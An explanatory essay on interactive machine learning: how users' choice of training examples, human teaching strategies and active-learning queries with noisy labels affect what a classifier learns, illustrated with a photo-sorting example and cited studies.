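In this example, the learner could have represented a perfect cut-off. It missed it because it compares averages instead of counting mistakes, and the gleaming pixels have too much influence on the averages. Something similar must have happened on the runway. The experienced user's classifiers were also linear, so linear rules with fewer than 10,000 errors existed, but Fisher's method didn't find them when it had all the data. Its assumptions about the shape of the classes were wrong, and the user compensated for them. Probably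 no linear rule was perfect, but the common explanation that a linear classifier couldn't fit the task can't account for the difference between 47,000 and 10,000 errors.

Learners often minimise a stand-in for the number of mistakes, because the number itself is hard to minimise. Researchers had noticed that programs that request labels for the examples they are least sure about sometimes ended up with better parameters than programs trained on all the data. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, prove that training on these uncertain examples moves the model, on average, in a direction that reduces a smoothed count of its mistakes, even though each update uses the stand-in. Examples far from the boundary, like the gleaming pixels, no longer affect the model. A user who paints along the edge of the classifier's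 mistakes may have the same effect, though the proof covers only the program's choices. Uncertainty sampling can also reach different results depending on where it starts.

### From a biased sample to a worse model

The objection to user-picked examples is usually a single step, from "the sample is biased" to "the model will be worse". Written out, it has three premises:

1. The user's examples follow a different distribution from the target. This is nearly always true, and Harvey and Porter's first rounds are what it looks like in practice.
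2. The learner therefore ends up with a different rule than random examples would have given it. This is often true but can fail. If one of the candidate rules is perfect and the labels are correct, no choice of examples counts against that rule. The user only has to include cases that expose its rivals. She can label far too many night pictures without doing any harm, but if she shows no screenshots, a rule that puts them all in the album may survive.
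3. The rule learned from random examples is the better one. Given enough examples, this holds for a learner that picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes, because a large random sample shows which candidate that is. It can fail for a learner that minimises something else, as it did on the runway. It can also fail when examples are few, as with the expert who always corrected the mistake nearest the true cut-off.

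The third premise involves misspecified models. If a model matches the task, training on all the data converges on the right answer, and a user who picks examples can at best speed this up. Harvey and Porter therefore expect users to improve less on random sampling when the classifier suits the problem better. If the model is too limited, it must make some mistakes. The training examples determine where it makes them, and the user may know which ones she can accept.

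That also lets her choose badly. A user who keeps painting gleaming pixels, because they are the easiest to recognise as aircraft, pushes the cut-off in the example up towards 5. The argument doesn't show that people will pick the helpful bias, and the novice's results suggest that doing so takes some skill.

### Curated training sets

Since 2025, several studies have compared selected training data with larger amounts of unselected data. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out the theory for a linear classifier with a squared penalty. They compared keeping only the hardest examples with keeping everything, when data were scarce or abundant and when labels followed the true rule or a somewhat wrong one. A small set of hard examples gave lower error when data were abundant and the labels followed the true rule. In the other three situations,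 keeping everything gave lower error.

Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain conflicting results from language models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, one model scored 56.7% after training on 1,000 selected examples and 53.3% after training on the pool of 59,000 they came from. On the hardest AIME questions, models trained on larger sets usually did better. They scored 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million, though a model trained on 114,000 scored lower than the one trained on 10,000. These sets came from different sources, so they differ in more than size.

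The theory is about discarding labels that have already been collected. The woman with the photographs has so few labels that discarding any would be a mistake. She needs to decide which photograph to label next, and for that decision the right comparison is between the set she picks and a random set of the same size.

Selected examples can do better in that comparison, as they did with the chatbot conversations. In *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025), the test accuracy of a simple classifier of film reviews rose from 0.614 to 0.627 after training on all the additional data. Adding only the 60% that an algorithm scored as most useful raised it to 0.644, whereas adding random portions did worse than adding everything. The gains are modest, and the algorithm could calculate each example's effect on the model, which a person can only guess.

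Evidence on people's own choices is scarcer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let users help decide which behaviours of a simulated robot to compare when teaching it what they preferred. This gave more useful feedback than showing them one pair at a time or leaving the choice to the program, even with the same number of comparisons. However, participants in the user study were told to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time, so their own choices supplied only part of the data.

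One reason to mix sources in this way applies to picked examples generally. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scores each candidate example by how much it would help if added to a random pool. Its main strategy fills half of the training set with the highest-scoring examples and the other half with random ones. Taking only the top scorers may help more at first, but the set then no longer resembles the random pool, so the scores become less reliable. Similarly, a user picks an example because of what the current model gets wrong, and the more of her training set consists of such picks, the less she can tell how the next one will affect the model.

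If the woman labels 100 photographs of her choice and 100 picked at random, she gives up some of the benefit of choosing well. In return, the random half includes about 33 of the screenshots she would have skipped. It also gives her a rough estimate of the class proportions, though she would need a larger sample to estimate the proportion for her grandmother, who appears in about two pictures in a hundred.

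Adding the wrong sort of data can make a model worse on particular groups of cases, even if the user chose the data carefully. In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) study cases in which adding training data from some sources lowers a model's performance on key subgroups. If the photograph program is too limited to handle portraits and crowd scenes equally well, fifty more portraits could improve its overall accuracy but make it miss more of the relatives at the back of the wedding photographs. The user would see this only by checking the crowd scenes separately.

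## Examples chosen in order to teach

The woman with the photographs usually picks examples to teach the program something, rather than at random. In *Three Assertions about Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2013) argued that the examples human teachers choose are not i.i.d., even when the teachers are not optimal, and that learners should take advantage of this. Importance weights are meant to cancel the effect of a user's choice of examples, whereas on Zhu's view the learner should treat the choice as further evidence about the target concept. This can work only if people choose in ways that a learner can predict.

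### Two labels for 20,000 photographs

Suppose the woman wants an album of everything since she moved house. Her 20,000 photographs are sorted by date, and the target concept is a cut-off point in that order. She needs to label only the last photograph from before the move ("no") and the first one after it ("yes"), because only one cut-off fits both labels.

The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every other candidate. For a whole set of candidates, it is the number that the hardest concept in the set needs. For cut-offs on a line it is 2. (If she took all the photographs after the move, a "yes" for the earliest is enough.)

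Other ways of choosing examples need many more labels. After 200 random labels, the cut-off could still lie anywhere between the nearest "no" and the nearest "yes", a gap of about 200 photographs on average. A program that chose its own questions could halve the range with each one and find the cut-off in at most 15 questions. The woman needs only two labels because she already knows where the cut-off is. Zhu's general formula for the best set of examples minimises the learner's future error plus the effort of teaching.

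### Starting with the toothbrush

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people teach this way. They gave 31 participants photographs of everyday objects on cards. Each participant laid the cards along a ruler, from objects nobody could pick up with one hand to objects anybody could, with a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and marked each card "graspable" or "not graspable". Participants then taught the distinction to a humanoid robot by holding up cards and saying the label. The researchers asked them to use as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but didn't learn, so its reactions could not favour one way of teaching over another.

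Two cards, one on each side of the boundary, would have been enough. People used about eight on average, and nobody began at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most explained afterwards that they wanted to start with clear examples.

Khan and colleagues sorted the teachers into three groups by strategy. Fourteen started with one object from each side, usually extreme ones, and worked inwards. Another fourteen moved along the line from one end towards the other, and three showed only graspable objects. (Zhu's later slides give 48%, 42% and 10%, which would move one person from the second group to the first.) The three who showed only graspable objects were all among the 16 who could speak freely, and they had explained to the robot why the objects were graspable. Khan and colleagues report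 this as a significant effect of free speech, but the evidence is weak, because all three would still be among those 16 about one time in eight if free speech made no difference.

### Why clear examples can be the right ones

The cards lay in a line, but a real object has many other features. Suppose a teacher shows a mug that is just graspable and a pot that is just too big. If the mug is white and the pot is black, a learner that uses colour may conclude that white things are graspable. A toothbrush and a building may also differ in colour, but they differ as much as possible in graspability, so the learner is more likely to settle on graspability instead of colour.

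Khan and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let graspability run from 0 to 1, with the true cut-off at 1/2. The learner considers cut-offs on every feature, keeps those that fit the examples, and picks one of them at random. The teacher shows a "yes" at position a and a "no" at 1 − a. Let c be the total length of the ranges in which cut-offs on irrelevant features still fit. The learner's expected error is lowest at

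a = (1 + √(c² + 2c) − c) / 2.

Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so nine irrelevant features give c = 3. The best position is then a = 0.94, close to the extreme. With no irrelevant features, c = 0 and the best position is a = 1/2, which is the boundary.

With c = 3, a pair at the boundary leaves only cut-offs on irrelevant features, so the learner is wrong half the time. A pair at 0.94 and 0.06 reduces its error to about 44%. Further examples soon rule out most of the irrelevant features, since labels unrelated to colour are unlikely to line up with it by chance. For ten features, the formulas place the second pair at about 0.82 and 0.18, the third at 0.70 and 0.30, and the fourth at 0.61 and 0.39, much like the people who worked inwards from the extremes.

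The account was proposed after the data were collected, and it doesn't explain the fourteen people who moved along the line. But it predicts that people will start at the boundary if the objects have no irrelevant features. Zhu's slides list a second task, called "lines", in which 56% of 32 people used the boundary strategy. This result is consistent with the prediction, but the slides don't describe the procedure, so something else may have differed between the tasks.

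Whether clear examples waste the user's time therefore depends on which possible rules the learner is choosing between. The expert who always corrected the most glaring mistake barely helped a learner that only had to find a cut-off, but a program that sorts photographs by hundreds of features may need the obvious cases first.

### A pink triangle on a square

Even when a concept is clearly defined, people's teaching is far from optimal. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, had 24 people use pairs of paper shapes to teach a robot called Simon the concept "house", defined as a pink triangle above a square. Each pair had six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece), three of which mattered. The robot considered every rule that requires particular values for some of the features and dropped those that conflicted with the examples.

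The best teacher needs five examples:

1. She shows any house. Each of its six features may or may not be required, so 2⁶ = 64 rules remain.
2. She shows a second house that differs in all three features that don't matter. Only the three shared features can be required, which leaves 8 rules.
3. She shows three pairs that are not houses, each of which lacks just one of the required features. Each of them halves the number of rules, to 4, then 2, then 1.

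Only six of the 24 people narrowed the possible rules down to one, using about 11 examples on average. Only two gave a second house that differed in all three irrelevant features. About a third of the examples of "not a house" were as informative as possible. The others changed too many features at once or ruled out no additional rules.

These teachers still did much better than random sampling. Of the 552 possible pairs, 16 are houses, so random draws would take about 35 tries on average to reach the first house, whereas 22 of the 24 people began with one. A user also doesn't need to rule out all but one rule. Simon predicted by majority vote among the remaining rules, and for 14 people he eventually classified every pair correctly. The other ten stopped while he was still making mistakes.

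In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon the same concept without instructions and then taught it "ice cream", a circle above a yellow triangle. Before the second concept, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible. The request hardly changed the mix of good and bad examples. Some people stopped too early, and only two of the ten narrowed the possible rules to one.

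The other ten received an explanation of the best strategy. Over the first five examples, Simon's average F1 score was 0.72 with these teachers, 0.52 with those who had only been asked to be brief, and 0.82 with a perfect teacher. The teachers who received the explanation spent longer on each example than those asked to be brief, about 18 seconds instead of 11, but they needed far fewer examples, so the estimated time to reach perfect predictions was 56 seconds instead of 80.

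Even so, only one of the ten taught the concept in five examples. Most managed the two positive examples but had trouble with the negative ones. After showing that a green triangle underneath does not make an ice cream, they might try an orange one, which teaches the learner nothing new, instead of changing the next feature. People can adopt part of a good strategy when someone explains it, but a learner that assumed they would follow all of it would usually be wrong.

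### Words in the order people think of them

The order in which a person gives examples may also carry information. Suppose a user wants to sort sports articles and begins by listing phrases that indicate each sport, such as "touchdown" for football and "home run" for baseball. She will probably think of the best phrases first, and she may repeat some even when she can see the list.

Jun, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Human-Generated Lists*, model how people list items as sampling with reduced replacement, or SWIRL. Each item has a size, and the chance of drawing it is its size divided by the total size of all items. After each draw, the drawn item's size is multiplied by a discount factor. A factor of 1 leaves the sizes unchanged, which gives ordinary independent sampling, while a factor of 0 prevents any item from being repeated.

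Take two items, A with size 3 and B with size 1, and a discount of 0.2. The chance that A comes first is 3/4, or 0.75. If it does, its size falls to 0.6, and its chance of coming second is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. If B comes first, B's size falls to 0.2, and A's chance of coming second is 3/3.2 = 0.9375. Overall, the chance that A comes second is

0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.9375 ≈ 0.516.

The draws are not identically distributed, because A's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.516. They are not independent either, because A's chance on the second draw depends heavily on the result of the first.

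A learner can use the order of a list to infer which items are larger. The list "A, B" has a probability of 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.469, and "B, A" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9375 = 0.234. Both lists contain the same items, but the first is twice as likely, so the order is evidence that A is the larger item. Given many lists, SWIRL estimates the sizes and the discount by finding the values that make those lists most probable.

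Jun and colleagues collected lists from 135 students, who had 15 minutes to name phrases that would help to classify sports articles, film reviews or university web pages. The students saw the names of the classes but no documents. If "goalie" has a size of 0.4 for soccer and 0.1 for hockey, the program expects 80% of the articles that contain the word to be about soccer and 20% about hockey. The researchers fed such expectations to two kinds of classifier. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers with every volunteered phrase counted equally, and they also tried a simple vote in which each phrase in a document counts once for its class. The accuracies were:

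| Classifier and documents | Order used | Phrases counted equally | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, sports | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.875 |
| Logistic regression, films | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression, web pages | 0.463 | 0.444 | 0.426 |
| Naive Bayes, sports | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.875 |
| Naive Bayes, films | 0.687 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Naive Bayes, web pages | 0.659 | 0.651 | 0.426 |

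Using the order raised accuracy in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, and made no difference for films with logistic regression. For sports with logistic regression, the simple vote scored slightly higher than SWIRL, but not significantly. The choice of classifier mattered far more on the web pages, where naive Bayes beat logistic regression by about 20 points. An older weighting scheme for logistic regression did worse than equal counting on all three collections.

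So the order of a list carries some information, but not much. SWIRL also learned from the lists of 27 to 56 people for each subject, and one user's list would give much weaker evidence about the sizes. Even a good model of how people make lists can't correct for what those people don't know. For example, the students suggested "facebook" as a sign of a student's page, but the web pages dated from 1997, before Facebook existed.

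Jun and colleagues mention that people also list related items in runs, such as pets, then predators, then fish, but SWIRL does not model this habit. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found clusters of this kind when people taught regular expressions (patterns that match certain strings of text) by giving strings that did or did not match. The clusters meant that the examples were neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable (their order mattered), but they could greatly help a learner that took them into account.

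Nearly identical examples can teach a lot when their labels differ. If a teacher shows that "ab12" matches and "ab1x" does not, the contrast shows exactly what matters. The best negative examples of a house work in the same way. The 5,000 similar pixels in the brush strokes were only about as informative as 20 independent ones because they repeated the same label.

### What she would have shown instead

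Besides detecting such habits, a learner can try to infer why the teacher chose one example over another. Suppose the program has established that the woman's sister belongs in the family album, and assigns a probability of one half to the dog belonging too. It shows the woman one photograph of each and prompts her to add one that belongs, and she adds the photograph of her sister.

The program's conclusion should depend on how it models her choice of photograph. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three assumptions about such choices. Under the first, weak sampling, a process unrelated to the concept selects the photograph and she only labels it. The sister's photograph would get the same label whether or not the dog belongs, so the probability that the album excludes the dog stays at 1/2. Under the second, strong sampling, she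 picks at random from the photographs that belong. She would be certain to pick the sister if the dog doesn't belong, but would pick her only half the time if it does, so the probability that the album excludes the dog rises to 2/3.

Under pedagogical sampling, she picks the photograph that will best help the learner. In symbols, for an example d and a concept h,

P(teacher shows d, given h) ∝ P(learner infers h, given d)^α

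P(learner infers h, given d) ∝ P(teacher shows d, given h) × P(h),

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and α sets how strongly she favours helpful examples. At α = 0 she picks at random among the examples that fit, and a very large α means that she always picks the most helpful one. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1.

Each formula depends on the other, so the program can start with strong sampling and alternate between them. If the dog belongs in the album, showing the dog would lead the learner to give the right album a probability of 1, while showing the sister would lead it to give only 1/3. The user therefore shows the dog three times as often as the sister. When the learner takes this into account, a photo of the sister becomes stronger evidence against the dog, and the probability that the album excludes the dog rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Further rounds give 6/7, 8/9 and so on, approaching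 1. In the limit, the learner assumes that the user would certainly have shown the dog if it belonged.

The same idea applies when all the examples are true but some are more useful than others. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) points out that 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both correct lists of examples of "even number". Random draws with replacement from a fixed set are equally likely to produce either list, but only the second helps much, because the first suggests that the concept is "the number 2".

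Shafto and colleagues tested whether people teach and learn like this. In one game, 18 people marked two points on a board to show a learner where a hidden rectangle was. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. The participants were teaching at the boundary, which also fits Khan and colleagues' explanation, because a point on a board has no colour or purpose to distract the learner.

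Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle tended to draw the rectangle with those points near its corners, but learners who chose the points themselves didn't. The pattern was less reliable when one point was inside and the other outside. People who had first played the role of teacher still put the inside point near a corner, while people who hadn't did the reverse.

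A second experiment shows how the same reasoning can mislead. Eighty-four people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. For some, a teacher had picked the lines, typically one short, one medium and one long. Others saw random examples, which tend to lie closer to the average. The researchers told half of each group the truth about where the examples came from and the other half the opposite. People who saw random examples but thought a teacher had chosen them drew the narrowest category, apparently because they took the small spread as a sign that the teacher meant a narrow one.

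### Learning from the examples she passed over

Going back and forth between teacher and learner is practical for a few concepts but not for a model with thousands of adjustable parameters. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, found a shortcut. In each round the teacher sees a small set of examples, usually 20, along with the learner's current output for each, and picks the most helpful. The learner first trains on that example as usual. It then makes an extra adjustment based on how the chosen example differs from the others:

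new parameters = old parameters − ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ).

Here g is the gradient of the loss for the chosen example, and η is the step size. Ordinary training moves the model against g. ḡ is the average of the gradients over all the available examples, with more weight on those that a helpful teacher would be more likely to pick. β sets how strongly the learner assumes that the teacher picks helpful examples. If β is 0, the update is the same as in ordinary training. If all the examples would move the model in the same direction, g equals ḡ and the teacher's choice adds nothing to the update.

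With a simulated teacher, this learner improved much faster than one that trained only on the chosen examples. With a negative β, it also learned from a hostile teacher who always picked the least helpful example, while the ordinary learner barely improved. The teacher therefore doesn't have to be helpful, as long as the learner knows how the teacher chooses examples.

Yuan and colleagues then asked 20 students to teach the learner which squares of a coloured grid were good or bad. In each round, the students saw what the learner currently believed and ten arrows, each showing which way it should go from one square. They picked the most useful arrow. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better than the ordinary one on every measure, though not as well as with the simulated teacher. When a program picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner had no advantage, and its results varied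 much more. This result helps rule out another explanation for the gain with student teachers, which is that the extra adjustment also makes the learner move further in each round.

However, the students' task was unusually convenient because the researchers knew the grid and could draw correct arrows for the students to choose from. The woman's program has no record of which photographs belong in the album. For ordinary classification, the method needs a label for at least one of the examples she passed over. If she has to label 20 photographs before picking the best, the program could train on all 20 instead.

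### If she was not trying to teach

A teacher-aware learner needs people who choose examples to inform it, and many don't. The woman started with Christmas because it was at the top of the screen. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), which proposes a way to test how well language models infer a teacher's intent, allows for mixed motives. Its imaginary teacher maximises

τ × (benefit to the student) + (1 − τ) × (benefit to the teacher),

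where the teacher's benefit can take account of effort. A user who labels whatever is nearest would have a low τ.

To teach well, a person has to want to help the learner and also know what the learner might be thinking. In *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018), 20 people wrote examples to teach strangers that a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on it. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7, but only half of the 200 learners who saw their examples could then predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake.

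The teachers' examples were good enough for a learner that considered only simple combinations of blocks. When Aboody and colleagues gave them to a computer model of such a learner, it found the rule with at least 95% confidence for 15 of the 20 teachers. When the model considered 120 rules that could mix "and" with "or", it did so for only five. Some of the human learners thought of rules outside even this larger set, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell a word, and the teachers had not thought to rule these out.

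In the same study, removing the teaching assumption reduced the number of teachers for whom the model reached 95% confidence from 15 to 13 with the simple rules, and from five to two with the richer ones. The model also needed one more example on average. The assumption therefore helped, but less than giving the learner the right set of candidate rules.

Users probably know even less about a program's candidates than people know about each other's. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 users teach a program the coloured regions of a map by choosing pixels. While preparing the study, they found that people unfamiliar with machine learning had difficulty at first with even the simplest learning algorithms.

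The learner also needs an accurate model of how the person chooses, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, looked at what happens when that model is wrong. The album with the dog can illustrate their main result. Suppose the dog is as likely to belong as not. The penalty is the square of the probability that the program gives to the wrong album, so a program that ignored her choice and always said 50% would have a penalty of 0.25. If she picks at random, she shows the dog half the time when it belongs. If she teaches, she shows it three-quarters of the time. The average penalties are:

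| | She picks at random | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Program assumes random picks | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Program assumes teaching | 0.180 | 0.100 |

In both off-diagonal cases the learner's assumption is wrong, but the learner does worse when it wrongly assumes that she teaches. Milli and Dragan prove that this holds, with ties possible, in any task where the person and the learner want the same outcome. The proof has three steps. When the person teaches, a learner that assumes teaching does at least as well as one that assumes random picks. A learner that assumes random picks does at least as well when the person teaches as when she picks at random. When she does pick at random, a learner that assumes so does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, which therefore ranks last or ties for last among the four cases.

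A designer can't use the theorem alone to decide which program to build, because the two mistakes it describes involve different people. In the album example, assuming that the woman is teaching gains 0.011 if she is and loses 0.013 if she isn't, so the assumption helps on average if the chance that she is teaching exceeds about 55%. More elaborate reasoning makes both the possible gain and the possible loss larger. If the program is certain that she would have shown the dog, its penalty is zero when she reasons the same way and 0.25 when she picks at random, which is no better than ignoring her.

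Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved a figure across a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, and a robot had to work out which from the route. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route and earn them a bonus. These participants often went out of their way to cross several safe colours, or walked in loops over them.

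A robot that assumed people were teaching did best in simulations, as expected. With the real participants, it did slightly worse than a robot that treated their routes as ordinary behaviour, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of the participants better than the ordinary model did. But simulating such a mixture reduced the robot's accuracy by only ten percentage points, which was not enough to explain the result, so the participants must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

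A blend of the two models predicted people's routes much more accurately, but using it did not improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan show that a model can even predict behaviour better and support worse inferences. In their example with nine observations, one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does. Yet when Bayes' theorem is used to infer the answers, the first model gives the nine correct answers a joint probability of 0.125, and the second gives them 0.148. The first model predicts behaviour better overall because it better predicts how often people take an action that reveals the answer anyway, but it does worse on an action that is consistent with either answer.

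Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the success of Yuan and colleagues' learner. In Yuan and colleagues' study, students chose over many rounds from ten arrows that were also visible to the learner, and they could watch its beliefs change. Milli and Dragan's participants could take any route and got no response from the robot. A learner can probably interpret a choice more safely when it has access to the alternatives and the person can see what it has inferred. Sporring similarly warns that, in image tools, a teacher-aware learner can lose its advantage when people don't teach the way it assumes.

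### A learner that is easier to teach

The largest improvement in the table of penalties comes when the woman starts to teach. The penalty falls from 0.167 to 0.111, even though the program still assumes that she picks at random. Changing the program's assumption as well lowers the penalty only to 0.100. Milli and Dragan suggest that helping people teach, perhaps by building simpler robots, might work better than having the robot guess how they are teaching.

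Other results support this. Cakmak and Thomaz sped up early learning by explaining a three-step strategy to teachers, without changing the learner. Aboody and colleagues showed new learners two similar machines before the old examples, so that they would think about combinations of blocks instead of distances or spelling, and the learners' predictions improved. A photograph program could narrow its candidates similarly, for instance by ignoring the time of day. It could also display a message that it uses backgrounds as well as faces, which would give the woman a reason to include photographs of her sister on a beach, in a kitchen and in the snow.

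## Questions chosen by the learner and answered by a person

The woman making an album of all her photographs since she moved house needed to label only two, because she knew where the cut-off was. A program that doesn't know can still find it quickly if it chooses the photographs and she labels them. In active learning, the learner picks an unlabelled example, asks a person for its label, and uses the answer to decide what to ask next. The person no longer has to choose good examples, but the method relies heavily on her answers.

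### Halving the range

The 20,000 photographs are in date order, and the program first asks about number 10,000. If she took it after the move, the cut-off is in the first half of the collection; otherwise it is in the second. Each further question halves the remaining range, so after n questions the range is 1/2ⁿ of the collection, and after seven it is about 156 photographs.

Seven random labels would leave a gap of about 4,400 photographs on average between the last "no" and the first "yes", and that gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of random labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a larger example, in which binary search needs about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million.

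This calculation depends on two unstated assumptions, that every answer is right and that the person will answer every question for as long as the program keeps asking.

### One wrong answer

If one answer in ten is wrong, at random, the chance that all seven answers are right is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The chance falls to 21% for the 15 questions it can take to find the exact photograph.

Suppose she moved at photograph 6,000 but misclicks on the first question, telling the program that photograph 10,000 is from before the move. The program discards the first half of the collection, which contains the true cut-off, and never asks about it again. Every later question is about a photograph from after the move, so she correctly answers "yes" each time, and the search ends at the start of the second half. The album is missing 4,000 photographs that belong in it, and more questions would not recover them.

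A mistake on the tenth question would misplace only a handful of photographs, because the range is already small by then. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere, a 10% error rate would put the final answer off by about 1,100 photographs on average, however many questions the program asks. Labels for randomly chosen photographs would eventually give a better answer at the same error rate, because a learner that picks the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest labels keeps improving as it gets more of them.

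### Asking again

The simplest repair is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With 10% errors, the 15-question search then goes as follows:

| Times each question is asked | Total answers | Chance that all 15 majorities are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 21% |
| 3 | 45 | 65% |
| 5 | 75 | 88% |
| 7 | 105 | 96% |

Stopping as soon as four of the seven answers agree would reduce the 105 to about 67 on average. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) derives a general guarantee. If the search has n distinct questions and each answer is wrong with probability η, then all the majorities are right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of repeats R satisfies

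R ≥ ln(n/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²).

This bound is higher than necessary. It gives 18 repeats where the table shows that seven are enough for 95% confidence. At a 40% error rate, it gives 286.

A more efficient method keeps every possible cut-off and gives each one a weight. After each answer, the program multiplies the weights of the cut-offs that agree with the answer by 0.9 and the others by 0.1. It then asks about the photograph that divides the total weight most evenly. If the first answer is wrong, the half of the collection containing the true cut-off keeps a tenth of the weight, and the run of "yes" answers that follows gradually restores it.

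Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that algorithms based on such weights can find one of N positions with about

log₂N / (1 − H(η)) questions, where H(η) = −η log₂η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η),

plus some smaller terms that depend on the confidence required. For 20,000 photographs, the main term is about 14 questions with no errors, 27 with 10% errors, 51 with 20% and 490 with 40%.

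Both methods assume that errors in the answers are independent, which is doubtful when one person answers the same question repeatedly. If the woman sees a photograph five times in two minutes, she will remember her earlier answer, and if she mistakes a wolf for a husky, she will do so every time. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which several people label the same item and the majority decides. This helps unless they share the misconception. If only one person is available, the program could instead ask her about five neighbouring photographs, since nearly all of them have the same correct answer and she has to look at each one afresh.

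### The hardest photographs to label

An active learner usually fits a model to the labels it has, then asks a person to label the example closest to the model's boundary, a strategy called uncertainty sampling. The model is least certain about these labels, so they may be informative, but the person may find the same examples hard. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) mentions that wrong answers and refusals may be more frequent near the true threshold.

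Suppose that 5% of the photographs are borderline, and that she mislabels 30% of those and 2% of the rest. In a random sample, 3.4% of her labels would be wrong. If half of the program's questions are about borderline photographs, 16% of her labels would be wrong.

Asking at random is not necessarily better. In the search for a date, a wrong answer about a photograph close to the cut-off moves the result only slightly, whereas a misclick on one far from it can ruin the album. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared the two approaches on three public data sets about tumours, banknotes and telescope signals, with simulated errors and between 20 and 120 labels. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points in balanced accuracy (which gives both classes equal weight), averaged over the learning curve. On the tumour data, errors concentrated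 on difficult cases reduced this advantage more than random errors did, but this was not so on the other two sets. On average, uncertainty sampling never did worse than random sampling, even when 30% of the labels in the pool were wrong.

Uy also compared errors on difficult cases with about the same number of random errors. The errors on difficult cases did no detectable extra harm, which suggests that the main danger is the number of wrong labels the learner's questions lead to. But every simulated error rate was below 45%, so these results don't cover a user who is consistently wrong about one kind of case.

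Whether uncertainty sampling helped also depended on the measure. On the telescope data, it improved balanced accuracy, but when false alarms were limited to 1% of background events, the classifier detected 3.2 percentage points fewer of the real signals.

Real people's labels can vary more between easy and hard cases than most simulations allow. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56% to 69% on contested ones. If each comment had one right answer and people erred independently, their error rates would be about 5% on the clear-cut topics and 19% to 33% on the contested ones. Some comments may have no single right answer, however, and asking more people about those only shows how divided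 they are. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, object that active learning often rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when people have plausible reasons to disagree.

Ordinary active learning assumes that the person answering is never wrong, always answers, is the only source of answers, and costs the same to ask whatever the question. *Proactive Learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) makes these four assumptions explicit and drops them. Its method chooses the question and the person to ask together, weighing the value of an answer against its cost and the chance that it will be wrong or never come.

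This can change which question is best. One bit is the information a reliable answer gives about a photograph with even odds of being family. If the woman mislabels such photographs 30% of the time, her answer gives 0.12 bits. If the model gives another photograph 80% odds of being family and she mislabels that kind 2% of the time, her answer gives 0.60 bits, five times as much. The program should ask about the second photograph, even though the model is less uncertain about it.

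### A training set made of questions

Queries can mislead a learner even when every answer is right. Dasgupta describes a case that fits the date-ordered photographs. Suppose the woman wants an album of pictures taken in her present city, and the program looks for a single cut-off date. The first 45% of the collection is from elsewhere, the next 5% from a summer she spent in the city, the next 2.5% from elsewhere again, and the last 47.5% from the city. The best cut-off, just before the summer, misclassifies 2.5% of the photographs.

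The program starts with five random labels, and there is a 59% chance that they all miss the middle tenth of the collection, which includes the summer. If its first guess at the cut-off then falls after the summer, it asks about the photographs nearest to that guess and settles on the later changeover, which mislabels the whole summer. Its error is 5%, twice the minimum, and more questions will not reduce it. It never asks about the summer photographs because they lie well inside the part that its current rule labels "elsewhere".

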